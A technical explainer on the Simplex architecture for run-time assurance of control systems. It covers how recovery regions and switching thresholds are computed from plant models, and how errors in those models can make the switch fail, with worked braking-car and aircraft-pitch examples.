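# Recovery controllers in the Simplex architecture and the plant models they depend on

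## How the Simplex architecture divides work between two controllers

The Simplex architecture is a design for control systems in which two controllers share one machine. The *advanced controller* performs well and runs the machine nearly all the time, but its designers have not verified it, meaning they have not shown by proof or exhaustive analysis that it meets its requirements. The *recovery controller* is a simpler, less capable controller that they have verified. A third component, the *switching logic*, monitors the machine and switches control to the recovery controller when the machine is close to becoming unsafe. Engineers have applied the design to aircraft, spacecraft, cars and robots. They often discuss it under the broader name of *run-time assurance* (RTA), which keeps a system safe by monitoring it in operation and intervening, instead of verifying every component beforehand.

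The recovery controller's success depends on how the machine responds to it. Designers predict this response using a *plant model*, which consists of the equations, parameter values and bounds that they assume describe the machine. They derive the rule for when to switch controllers from the same model.

### Why anyone would run an unverified controller

Some components cannot be verified. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of a surgical patient who can press a button to get more morphine from a pump. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Other components are too complex to verify to the level the system requires. In the flight control system that Sha describes, the autopilot is certified to Level A, the strictest level for airborne software. The flight guidance system that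 steers the autopilot is too complex to be certified above Level C, but the whole system still has to meet Level A.

Sorting a list is a simple example of Sha's solution. Suppose a team can prove a slow sorting program correct but not a fast one. They can still use the fast one. A small verified component stops it from adding, altering or deleting items, a single pass through the output confirms that the items are in order, and a timer detects if it hangs. If the fast program fails the check or runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever faults the fast program has.

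Commands to a physical machine can't be checked this way, because there may be no way to tell whether a given steering command is "correct". Sha therefore uses a weaker test. The system rejects a command if it might put the machine in a condition that the simple controller can't handle, and accepts any other command, whether or not it is correct. The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its normal flight controller is elaborate software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

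According to Foo's lecture slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, what matters is having a simple, reliable core that secures the critical functions. An alternative is to write several different versions of the complicated software and let them vote, but Foo notes that splitting development effort this way can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. In their 2022 tutorial, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues advise against run-time assurance wherever a simple controller would do the whole job, since the extra components cost money, need testing and can themselves fail.

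### The control concepts behind the switch

Control engineers call the physical system under control, such as a car or an aircraft, the *plant*. The plant's *state* is the list of quantities that, together with future commands and disturbances, determines what the plant does next. For a car driving straight at a wall, distance to the wall and speed are enough. A *control input* is a command that changes the state, such as pressure on the brake pedal. *Feedback* means choosing each input from measurements of the state, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room.

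The *safe set* contains every state that violates no safety limit. If the limit is "do not hit the wall", a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is still in the safe set, even though no controller can prevent the crash. This example, from Hobbs and colleagues, shows why the safe set alone is a poor basis for switching controllers.

The designer needs an *invariant set*, which is a set of states that the plant, once inside, never leaves under a given controller. For example, the water in a bath with an overflow outlet stays below the rim however long the tap runs, provided it starts below the outlet and the outlet can carry the flow. Invariance depends on both the plant and the controller, so a different controller generally has a different invariant set.

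The *recovery region* contains the states from which the recovery controller is provably able, under the plant model, to keep the plant in the safe set. For the car, these are the combinations of distance and speed from which full braking stops it short of the wall. Designers usually construct the region as an invariant set lying entirely inside the safe set. (Readers who turn to the tutorial will find other labels there: Hobbs and colleagues say "constraint set" for the safe set, and keep "safe set" for the smaller invariant one.)

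One common proof of invariance uses a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like function of the state that decreases along every trajectory. A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so if it starts with too little energy to reach the rim, it never will, and we can know this without tracing its path. Similarly, if a designer finds a Lyapunov function for the plant under its recovery controller, they can choose a value and take the set of all states where the function is below it. A plant that starts in that set stays in it. Computing the recovery region includes finding the function and choosing the value.

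### One control cycle

A digital controller works in short cycles, often many per second. At the start of each cycle, sensors measure the plant's state, and both controllers compute a command from it. The switching logic then uses the plant model to predict the state that the advanced controller's command would produce one cycle later. If the predicted state lies in the recovery region, that command goes to the *actuators*, the motors, valves or brakes that act on the plant. Otherwise, the recovery controller's command goes to them.

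Hobbs and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on the car and the wall with a cycle of 0.1 seconds. The following numbers fit their model. Suppose the car is 2 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 1.9 metres per second, and can speed up or slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, here 1.805 metres, so it is in the recovery region with 0.195 metres to spare. The advanced controller proposes full acceleration. After 0.1 seconds, this would put the car 1.805 metres from the wall at 2.0 metres per second, and it would need 2.0 metres to stop. The switching logic therefore rejects the proposal and brakes. The car ends the cycle 1.815 metres from the wall at 1.8 metres per second and needs 1.62 metres to stop, so it still has 0.195 metres to spare.

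The car's state was still safe at the start of that cycle, so a test of the present state alone would have let the bad command through. The logic tests the next state instead. Since braking from inside the region always leads to another state inside it, this test keeps the car in the region from cycle to cycle, no matter what the advanced controller proposes. This reasoning relies on the plant model both to draw the region and to predict the next state. In practice, designers also leave a margin by placing the *switching threshold*, the boundary at which control passes to the recovery controller, some way inside the region.

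After an intervention, the logic has to determine whether to return control, a step called *reverse switching*. Some systems return control as soon as the test passes again. Others wait for a separate release condition, such as the end of a manoeuvre or a human operator's approval.

### From factory upgrades to learned controllers

The Simplex architecture began as a way to introduce new control software without stopping the system. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes this use and demonstrates it on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha, a co-author, restated the idea in 2001 under the slogan "using simplicity to control complexity". *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation Sha supervised, treats the architecture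 more broadly, as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Clark and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the term "run time assurance" to this framework in 2013, according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*. The term now also covers filters that adjust the advanced controller's command slightly instead of replacing it.

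The advanced controller can be a person rather than software. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the advanced controller, and the fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre was the recovery controller.

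Interest today centres on controllers that learn from data, especially neural networks. Simplex is attractive for these controllers because its safety proof assumes nothing about what is inside the advanced controller, so a team can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof. The same property first made Simplex useful for upgrades. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes pairing a possibly learned primary controller with a safe backup as common in autonomous systems. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the operating layer around systems that include large language and vision models, with emergency braking or a safe hover as possible recovery behaviours.

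Other recent work applies the pattern outside the steering loop. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies it to perception, the software that recognises obstacles, and lets the safe and learned parts cooperate. *GURU* (2026) arranges it in a hierarchy for engineering and operations, where learned agents make proposals, a validated solver or detect-and-avoid algorithm is the verified tier, and a rules engine decides between them. These are looser uses of the idea, because a recovery region in the strict sense needs a plant whose state evolves over time and a model of that evolution.

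### What the components are called

Many fields have reinvented the design, so its terminology is inconsistent. "Baseline controller" is the most confusing term, since some authors use it for the recovery controller and others for the advanced one. In aviation, the reference vocabulary comes from ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), better known as F3269. The unmanned aircraft committee of ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote it mainly for drones.

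| Term used here | Other names in research | Nearest term in ASTM F3269 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Controlled system | Larger System |
| Advanced controller | Primary, complex or high-performance controller | Complex Function |
| Recovery controller | Backup, safety, reversionary or high-assurance controller | Recovery Function |
| Switching logic | Decision module, monitor and decision logic | Safety Monitor and RTA Switch |
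| Safe set | Constraint set, allowable set | Safe State, delimited by Predefined Bounds |
| Recovery region | Safe set, safe operational region | Recovery Function Coverage |
| Switching threshold | Switching condition, activation condition | Safety Monitor Trigger Threshold |
| Plant model | System model, dynamics | No defined term |

The matches are approximate. ASTM's Larger System is whatever contains the run-time assurance system, so it can be a whole aircraft or one subsystem, and it includes the controllers as well as the plant. Recovery Function Coverage is the combined coverage of all the recovery functions, and its definition does not mention invariance. ASTM also adds a component that the basic Simplex diagram lacks, an Input Manager that validates data before the other assured components use it. ASTM defines no equivalent for the last row. The closest defined term is Dynamic Consistency,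 a check that independently measured variables agree according to "known models of behavior".

### The safety argument and its last premise

The safety argument for a Simplex system has four premises. If they all hold, the plant stays in the safe set after the switch, whatever the advanced controller did before it.

1. At the moment of the switch, the plant's state is in the recovery region.
2. From any state in the recovery region, the recovery controller keeps the plant in the safe set, according to the plant model.
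3. The software of the recovery controller and the switching logic is correct, runs on time, and is out of reach of faults in the advanced controller.
4. The plant behaves as the plant model describes.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. The first depends on accurate sensors and on a threshold that leaves enough margin. The second is a theorem that can be proved using a Lyapunov function. The third requires software verification, and Sha's list of what to verify mostly concerns this premise: faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component, and the simple component must meet its deadlines and function correctly under every fault in the stated fault model.

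None of this establishes the fourth premise. A software proof shows that the code meets its specification, which the designers wrote for a particular plant. On an icy road, a verified brake controller can issue the command its specification requires, at the right moment, and the car can still slide into a wall. The theorem in the second premise does not help, because it is about equations that no longer describe the car on ice. Ice also weakens the first premise, because the monitor compares the car's state with a region computed for a dry road and may report the car as recoverable when it is not.

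Hobbs and colleagues say that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly, and that real systems rarely, if ever, follow their models exactly. A sensible design therefore leaves room for small deviations, but damage is harder to allow for. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex deals well with software failures, but that a physical failure can change the plant's dynamics, and the original design may not work for the faulty plant. If a control surface jams, for example, the recovery controller's code is still correct, but nobody has proved that it can keep the damaged aircraft safe.

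## Computing the recovery region and the switching threshold

A Simplex safety proof comes out of a design procedure with five steps. All but the second depend directly on the plant model.

1. The designers write the plant model: equations of motion, values for their parameters, and bounds on anything the equations leave out, such as gusts.
2. They list the safety limits, which together define the safe set. These come from the task and the machine (a wall, a stall angle), although designers often add limits that keep the plant where the model is accurate.
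3. They choose the recovery controller and tune it on the plant model.
4. They find a recovery region and prove that the recovery controller, acting on the plant model, never lets the state leave it.
5. They work out how far the state can move before the recovery controller takes effect, and set the switching threshold that far inside the region. This calculation uses the plant model again, but with the advanced controller in charge.

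Finding some recovery region is usually easy. A car that must move very slowly and stay a kilometre from the nearest obstacle is safe under almost any model of its brakes, but its advanced controller can rarely drive. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, describe conservatism as the real challenge. The region should contain as many of the recoverable states as possible, because the system switches away from the advanced controller everywhere else. Designers use three main methods, which differ in how much of the recoverable space they capture and in the kind of model they need.

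### Ellipsoids for linear plants

In a linear plant model, the rate at which the state changes is a weighted sum of the state variables and the control inputs:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is the list of state variables and u the list of inputs. The matrix A, a table of numbers, describes how the plant moves by itself, and the matrix B describes how strongly each input acts on it. Wang and colleagues give such a model for the pitching motion of an aircraft. It has two state variables: the angle of attack α, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the pitch rate q, which is the speed at which the nose rises. The input u is the deflection of the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail. With angles in degrees and time in seconds, the model is

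dα/dt = −0.1686α + 0.9562q

dq/dt = −0.4002α − 0.3393q − 1.5313u

The number −1.5313 means that one degree of elevator deflection, acting alone for a second, lowers the pitch rate by about 1.5 degrees per second.

A linear recovery controller multiplies the measured state by fixed gains, u = Kx. In this example, u = −0.0023α + 0.6828q, which pushes the nose down when it is rising. (The article prints both gains with the opposite sign, but only the signs used here make the model stable and fit the article's other numbers.) Substituting this command into the model gives dx/dt = (A + BK)x, which describes the plant and its recovery controller together. The pitching motion now dies out about three times as fast as without control.

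Next, the designers look for a Lyapunov function of the form V = x'Px, where x' is x written as a row and P is a symmetric matrix. They choose a matrix Q for which x'Qx is positive for every state except zero, and solve the *Lyapunov equation* for P:

P(A + BK) + (A + BK)'P = −Q

The left side is what appears when one differentiates V along the plant's path, so the equation makes V fall at the rate x'Qx. If the plant is stable under its recovery controller, a suitable P always exists. Wang and colleagues choose x'Qx = 0.1(α² + q²) and obtain

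V = 0.1416α² + 0.1318αq + 0.0807q²

The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse, or an *ellipsoid* when there are more than two state variables. V always decreases under the recovery controller, so a state that starts inside this region can't leave it.

The ellipse also has to lie within every safety limit. Designers write each limit as a'x ≤ 1, where a is a list of constants, so an upper limit of 4 degrees on the angle of attack becomes α/4 ≤ 1. The largest value of a'x on the ellipsoid is the square root of a'P⁻¹a, so the ellipsoid respects the limit exactly when a'P⁻¹a ≤ 1. For the 4-degree limit, a'P⁻¹a is 0.71, so this ellipse passes, and α never exceeds about 3.4 degrees within it. For a 3-degree limit, a'P⁻¹a would be 1.27, and the designers would need a smaller ellipse or a different controller.

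The same test applies to actuator limits. Suppose the elevator can move 10 degrees either way. The recovery controller's command is a weighted sum of α and q, so the 10-degree stop is one more limit on the state. Inside the ellipse, the command stays below about 3.1 degrees, well within that limit. The proof needs this check because the equation for the plant under recovery control holds only while the elevator moves as far as the controller commands.

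Some limits exist only to keep the system in the range where the model is accurate. For an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart, Wang and colleagues use linear equations that are accurate only when the pole is nearly upright and turning slowly. They suggest keeping the pole within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of vertical and below 0.1 radians per second. A pole at 20 degrees may still be recoverable, but the proof based on the linear equations doesn't cover it.

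Different choices of K and Q give different ellipsoids. To find a large one, designers write the Lyapunov condition and the limit tests as *linear matrix inequalities*. Each requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive or negative definite, the matrix counterpart of a positive or negative number. Standard solvers can then search for the largest-volume ellipsoid that meets all the conditions. Wang and colleagues credit both the a'P⁻¹a test and this enlargement to work by Seto and Sha in 1999. In the version Bak and colleagues describe, the designer supplies A, B and the limits, and the solver returns both K and P. This combines steps 3 and 4 into one calculation, and an error in A or B affects both the controller and its region.

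Bak and colleagues give two reasons why even the largest ellipsoid leaves out many recoverable states. It contains only states from which the recovery controller never reaches its actuator limits, although a controller that briefly reaches them can often still recover. An ellipsoid also fits badly into the corners of a box-shaped safe set. A circle fills 79 per cent of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25 per cent of its box. Leaving out these states reduces performance but not safety, because it only makes the switch happen earlier than necessary. Wang and colleagues cover some of the excluded states by designing several recovery controllers, each with its own ellipsoid. The advanced controller can then operate anywhere inside these ellipsoids, and at the switch the logic selects a recovery controller whose ellipsoid contains the current state.

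### Barrier certificates for nonlinear plants

A *barrier certificate* is a function h of the state that is negative at every unsafe state and, once nonnegative, stays nonnegative under the recovery controller. The states with h ≥ 0 therefore form a recovery region. Some authors reverse the sign. The region need not be an ellipsoid, and the plant need not be linear or settle at a resting point.

The certificate for a car braking towards a stationary obstacle is short enough to check by hand. Let d be the gap in metres and v the speed in metres per second, and suppose the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is v²/12, so let h = d − v²/12, the distance left over after a full stop. During braking, the gap shrinks at v metres per second and the stopping distance shrinks at (2v/12) × 6 = v metres per second, so h stays constant. A car that starts braking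 with h ≥ 0 therefore stops before it hits the obstacle. However, h stays constant only if the brakes actually slow the car at the assumed rate.

In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues automatically compute barrier certificates for plants with several modes, each with its own equations. They look for polynomials that allow every condition on the certificate to be written as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. The numerical solver sometimes returns wrong answers, so they check its result with Z3, a logic solver that searches for any state that violates a condition.

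One of their plants is a water tank whose level must stay between 0 and 11. The controller alternately fills and drains the tank, so the level never settles, and a Lyapunov function built around a resting point would not apply. Their certificate, computed in about a second, gives a recovery region from 0.0384 to 10.9709, which is nearly the whole safe range.

Their other plant, a car approaching a stop sign, required more compromise. The sign was at position 11.3, but they obtained a certificate only after moving it 1.3 units towards the car in the model. They also altered some mode-switching conditions because the solver accepts only certain polynomials. In both examples they set disturbances to zero, although the method allows any disturbance within a stated bound.

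Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use certificates on a larger plant, a microgrid, which is a small local power network. A neural network regulates the voltage from its solar panels, and a conventional controller serves as the recovery controller. They start from an ellipse given by a Lyapunov function and use a solver to stretch it into other shapes that hold more states. The resulting polynomials have between 41 and 92 terms, depending on which power sources are connected. This solver also needs polynomial equations, so they first rewrote the controller's equations in that form, without approximation.

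### Reachability analysis

The most direct way to find recoverable states is to lay a grid over the state space and simulate the recovery from every grid point. Bak and colleagues calculate how long this would take for a plant with 11 state variables. With 100 grid values per variable, there are 10²² starting points, which would take 317 million years at a microsecond per simulation. A year of computing would allow about 17 values per variable, or one about every 20 degrees for an angle. The real state would almost always lie between grid points, where the designers have no result.

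*Reachability analysis* follows sets of states instead of single points. Starting from a box of states, the software uses the plant model to calculate a set that contains every state the plant could reach. It deliberately overestimates this set to cover its own inaccuracies. If the set avoids all unsafe states and ends inside a region the designers have already proved safe, every state in the box is recoverable. The method works for plant models with nonlinear equations, several modes and actuators that hit their limits.

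Yang and colleagues describe its drawbacks. The number of sets tends to grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The overestimate tends to grow with the length of the recovery, and may become too large for the calculation to prove anything. Engineers also need expertise and a good deal of trial and error to tune the software. Storing the results for use on board is also difficult. Bak and colleagues cite a nine-variable biological model for which one reachability tool produced about 300 kilobytes per time step.

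Bak and colleagues avoid the long calculation by combining reachability with an ellipsoid computed in advance using linear matrix inequalities. During operation, the advanced controller may take the plant outside the ellipsoid as long as a short reachability calculation confirms that the recovery controller could bring it back without breaking a limit. Once the plant is back inside, the proof for the ellipsoid covers the rest of the recovery, however long it lasts.

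This *real-time reachability* algorithm has to finish before a deadline, so it was designed to put speed ahead of long-term accuracy. It tracks a box that contains all the possible states. For each face of the box, it finds the fastest rate at which any nearby state could push the face outwards, moves the faces accordingly, and repeats until it has covered the recovery time. If time is left, it starts again with steps half as long, which usually gives a tighter box. The algorithm uses the plant model through a function, supplied by the designers, that bounds how fast each state variable can change in any given box of states. If the true rate exceeds those bounds, the real state can be outside the box.

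For an inverted pendulum with limited control force, Bak and colleagues report that their method expanded the advanced controller's region by 227 per cent compared with the ellipsoid alone, against a best possible improvement of 247 per cent in their simulations. The journal version, *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), describes the region as "over twice as large", so 227 per cent may be the new size and not the increase. Either way, the method captured more than nine-tenths of the region that was recoverable in simulation. The paper also describes runs on ARM processors and small Atmel microcontrollers, the kind of hardware found in embedded controllers.

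All these methods need the plant model as explicit equations or bounds, which engineers rarely have. Johnson, one of Bak's co-authors, makes this point in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018). Industrial teams more often have a block-diagram simulation, and some of the blocks may be compiled code that nobody can inspect.

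Damare and colleagues modelled their microgrid in a detailed power-system simulator, so they had to write a simpler set of equations for the proof. They compared the two models over 100 trajectories from random starting states. Average voltage differences ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 per cent across three network configurations, and the largest difference was 0.21 per cent. The two models agree closely, but neither was compared with a physical microgrid.

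### Placing the threshold inside the region

The switching threshold has to lie inside the recovery region, not at its edge, because the recovery controller takes effect only after a delay. The switching logic samples the state once per control period, and the computer and actuators take time to respond. During this delay, the plant keeps following the advanced controller's commands.

Let T be the control period plus all these delays. Let F be the maximum rate at which the state can change under any command the actuators can carry out and any disturbance within the assumed bounds. In time T the state moves by at most F × T. If it starts inside the region and further than that from the edge, it is still inside when the recovery controller takes effect. Designers therefore shrink the region by F × T on every side and use the edge of the smaller region as the threshold. *A Distributed Simplex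 Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a common technique, with one time step as T.

The margin for the aircraft is easier to measure in units of V. With the elevator free to move 10 degrees either way and no gusts, V can rise by at most about 9.6 per second inside the ellipse, according to the model. If T is 0.02 seconds, V can rise by 0.19 before the recovery controller acts. The logic should then switch when V reaches 0.81 instead of 1, which makes the ellipse a tenth shorter in every direction.

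Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 metres per second. The designers assume that its brakes slow it at 6 metres per second squared and that T, which includes the control period and the time the brakes need to act, is 0.1 seconds. The car covers 20 × 0.1 = 2 metres before it starts to slow down, and then needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. The switching logic must therefore hand control to the recovery controller at a gap of 2 + 33.3 = 35.3 metres.

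The 2-metre margin is enough only if the car holds its speed during the delay, as it would if a separate limiter capped it at 20 metres per second. If the advanced controller can instead accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared, then after 0.1 seconds the car could be doing 20.3 metres per second and have covered 2.015 metres. It would need another 34.34 metres to stop, so the threshold would have to be 36.4 metres. Sensor errors also raise the threshold. If the limiter works but the measured gap could be wrong by 0.5 metres and the measured speed by 0.2 metres per second, the car should switch at 36.5 metres.

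The cycle-by-cycle test can use a smaller margin because it uses the advanced controller's actual command instead of allowing for the worst one. Yang and colleagues run this test with reachability analysis and also check that the plant enters no unsafe state between samples. Their safety proof requires that the plant start in a recoverable state and that commands change only between periods.

Damare and colleagues replace the reachability calculation with a formula. They predict the value of h one period ahead from its current value and its rates of change, subtract a bound on the prediction error, and switch if the result is zero or less. The accelerating car shows why they need the error bound. Its spare distance h initially falls at 30 metres per second. At that rate, h would fall by 3 metres in 0.1 seconds, but it actually falls by about 3.02 metres because the car is gaining speed. Their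 bound holds only within stated ranges of the state variables, so the logic also switches if the plant could leave those ranges during the period.

To find out how early this rule switches, they ran it 100 times with a controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the logic switched after 127.4 control periods, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would otherwise have exceeded its limit at 130.2 periods. Switching this late gives the advanced controller nearly all the available room but leaves little allowance for a wrong parameter value.

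The time the check takes counts towards T. For one online reachability algorithm, *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* gives a smallest guaranteed computing time of 32.861 milliseconds on an Infineon microprocessor. A car at 20 metres per second travels 0.66 metres in that time. Delays in the advanced controller are less serious. In the microgrid tests, the neural network ran on a computer off campus, and its commands arrived one control period late. The delay could worsen the network's performance, but the safety argument still held because the switching logic tested each late command against the current state.

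Reverse switching needs a wider margin than forward switching, or control would pass back and forth between the controllers. Mehmood and colleagues return control only when h exceeds several times the one-period margin, so that the plant can run for several periods before another switch. Damare and colleagues use a rule of thumb for the same purpose, which is enough because the forward switching rule still protects the plant if control returns too soon.

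### The assumptions behind the proof

Designers state some assumptions explicitly. Wang and colleagues exclude sensor and actuator failures, and Yang and colleagues assume reliable hardware because Simplex is not intended to tolerate hardware faults. Other assumptions are easy to miss because they are terms left out of an equation. The stopping-distance formula, for example, has no term for road slope. The table lists the assumptions for the braking car and the parts of the proof that rely on them, identified by their step numbers in the design procedure.

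| Assumption | In the braking example | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The gap closes at the car's speed, and braking lowers the speed at a constant rate | Step 4, to show that h stays constant under braking; step 5, to predict the car's motion before braking |
| Actuator strength and limits | The brakes deliver 6 m/s² until the car stops, and the limiter holds the speed to 20 m/s | Step 4, to turn the recovery command into motion; step 5, to find the worst command the advanced controller can give |
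| Disturbance bounds | No downhill slope or tailwind pushes the car forward | Step 4, to show that no disturbance can carry the state across the region's edge; step 5, as part of F |
| Delay | Braking begins within 0.1 seconds, including the control period | Step 5, as T |
| State estimate | The sensors give the exact gap and speed | During operation, to conclude that the car is in the recovery region at the moment of the switch |
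| Environment | The road is dry and the obstacle stays still | Step 1, for the value of 6 m/s²; step 2, for a safe set that does not move during the recovery |

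## What a wrong plant model does to the switch

Suppose the road is wet, and the brakes slow the car at 4 metres per second squared instead of the 6 its designers assumed. At 20 metres per second, the car now needs 2 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 52 metres to stop, but the switching logic still waits until the gap is 35.3 metres. The car covers 2 metres before the brakes act. In the remaining 33.3 metres, the square of its speed falls from 400 to 400 − 2 × 4 × 33.3, or about 133, so the car hits the obstacle at about 11.5 metres per second (42 kilometres per hour). Every component worked as specified. The sensors were accurate, the logic switched at the specified gap, and the recovery controller applied full braking within 0.1 seconds.

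Once the gap fell below 52 metres, handing control to the recovery controller could no longer prevent the crash. The logic still classified the car as recoverable for the next 16.7 metres, or 0.8 seconds, before it switched. At a gap of 45 metres, for example, it calculated h = 45 − 20²/12, or 11.7 metres to spare, but the car needed 50 metres for braking alone.

The table gives the outcome for other values of the true braking, with the same switch at 35.3 metres.

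| True braking (m/s²) | Gap needed at 20 m/s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27.0 m | Stops 8.3 m before the obstacle |
| 6 | 35.3 m | Stops at the obstacle with nothing to spare |
| 5.9 | 35.9 m | Hits it at 2.6 m/s |
| 5 | 42.0 m | Hits it at 8.2 m/s |
| 4 | 52.0 m | Hits it at 11.5 m/s |
| 2 | 102.0 m | Hits it at 16.3 m/s |

Impact speed grows with the square root of the shortfall in braking, so even an assumed value less than 2 per cent too high causes a collision at 2.6 metres per second. Switching at 36.5 metres to allow for sensor errors would also prevent a collision with braking as weak as 5.8 metres per second squared, but only when the sensors were accurate.

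### How one wrong number spreads

The braking design uses the assumed deceleration of 6 metres per second squared to set the edge of the recovery region and the switching threshold. Full braking needs no tuning, so an error in that figure affects nothing else in the design. Most recovery controllers use feedback, however, and their designers also derive the feedback gains from the plant model.

*SL1-Simplex* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2020) models a car that has to hold a set speed without letting its wheels slip too much. The state is the wheels' turning speed and the car's forward speed. A single number k describes each surface's grip by relating the friction on the wheel to the amount of slip, and k appears in all four entries of the matrix A. The feedback gains, the recovery region and the switching threshold all come from A, so if the designers measure k on asphalt and the car drives onto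 snow, all three are wrong. Mao and colleagues conclude that no single model built in advance can cover both surfaces.

The test for membership of the region does not detect any of this. In the aircraft example, the logic calculates V from the stored matrix P and compares it with the threshold of 0.81. With the angle of attack α at 1 degree and the pitch rate q at 1 degree per second, V is 0.35, well inside the region, whether or not the tail is damaged. The damage changes whether V will fall from there under the recovery controller, but the formula for V does not depend on that. The cycle-by-cycle test predicts the plant's next state, but it uses the same wrong model. Detecting the error requires a separate signal, a residual, that compares the predicted motion with the measured motion.

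### Which failures are dangerous

An optimistic model makes the recovery region too large and the switch too late, and a pessimistic model does the opposite. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) states that overestimating the region is unsafe, while underestimating it only degrades performance. With a pessimistic model, the car with true braking of 8 metres per second squared stops 8.3 metres earlier than it had to. But underestimating the region is safe only for the hazards that the safe set accounts for. An unnecessary emergency stop may be dangerous if another car is close behind, and a model with one car and one obstacle cannot represent that danger.

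Switching can also come too late when the region is roughly right, because the margin inside it depends on how the plant moves before the recovery controller takes effect. Jäger and colleagues ran into this problem with a delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control period ahead was enough to keep the robot safe. They then used a more realistic simulator, which included dynamics that the equations left out, to find how far ahead the switching logic had to predict. Tests on the physical robot gave a similar result.

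A recovery controller that destabilises the changed plant is harder to deal with, because switching earlier doesn't help. The designers use the model to choose how strongly the controller corrects each deviation. If the plant responds more strongly or later than the model predicts, each correction overshoots and the next one has more to undo. Mao and colleagues saw a fixed-gain controller fail in a simulation of a one-fifth-scale truck driving on grass at a target speed of 15 metres per second. They had fitted the controller's model to three seconds of data from the truck on the same grass, but the remaining error was enough to make the truck lose control. When they added a term that estimated the error and cancelled much of it, the truck held its speed and its wheels stayed within the slip limit.

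In a case like this, the switch itself can cause the accident. The advanced controller may be coping with the changed plant, perhaps because it adapts or because its designers trained it on many surfaces. The logic then transfers control to a recovery controller that can't cope. The usual safety argument leaves out this possibility because it is based on the assumption that the recovery controller is always the safer of the two.

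The last kind of failure is repeated switching between controllers. Designers use the model to size the gap between the threshold for switching to the recovery controller and the point for switching back, so a plant that moves faster than expected crosses that gap sooner. Often this only worsens performance and adds wear on the actuators.

It can also be dangerous, because switching between controllers that are each stable can make the whole system unstable. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure whose value may jump upwards at a switch. The plant must therefore stay under each controller long enough for the value to fall by more than the next jump. Mao and colleagues calculate this minimum time from the model. Suppose that each switch can double the value and that, according to the model, the value halves every second. A stay of just over one second is enough.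 If the real plant takes two seconds to halve the value, then with the same stay the value can be about 41 per cent higher after each switch than after the previous one.

A wrong model can also lead the logic to return control during a failed recovery. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) simulates several controllers starting outside the safe set, at h = −1.35. One made no allowance for error in the plant's parameters. It brought the plant back to h = 0 in 0.7 seconds, but the plant left the safe set again and was at h = −5.3 after five seconds. Another controller, which adapted to the unknown parameters and kept a margin, took 0.5 seconds, and the plant stayed safe. A logic that released control as soon as the plant re-entered the safe set would have treated both recoveries as successful.

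### How much error a Lyapunov certificate tolerates

A Lyapunov proof can still hold when the plant model is slightly wrong. In the proof, V falls at a definite rate, so V can rise only if the error is large enough to overcome that rate. The aircraft pitch model from Wang and colleagues has few enough numbers to work out by hand how large an error the proof allows.

Let e be the model error, expressed as the number of degrees of extra elevator deflection that would have the same effect on the aircraft. Control engineers call an error of this kind *matched*, because it acts on the plant in the same place as the control input. The real aircraft then follows

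dx/dt = Ax + B(u + e)

With the recovery controller's command substituted for u, the rate of change of V is

dV/dt = −0.1|x|² + 2x'PBe

where |x| = √(α² + q²) is the *norm* of the state, its distance from steady flight. The first term is the fall that the original proof guarantees, with Q = 0.1I, where I is the identity matrix. The second term is the effect of the error, and it can't exceed 2|PB||x||e|. The entries of PB are −1.5313 × 0.0659 = −0.1009 and −1.5313 × 0.0807 = −0.1236, so |PB| is 0.1595. V therefore keeps falling as long as

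|e| < 0.1|x| / (2 × 0.1595) = 0.31|x|

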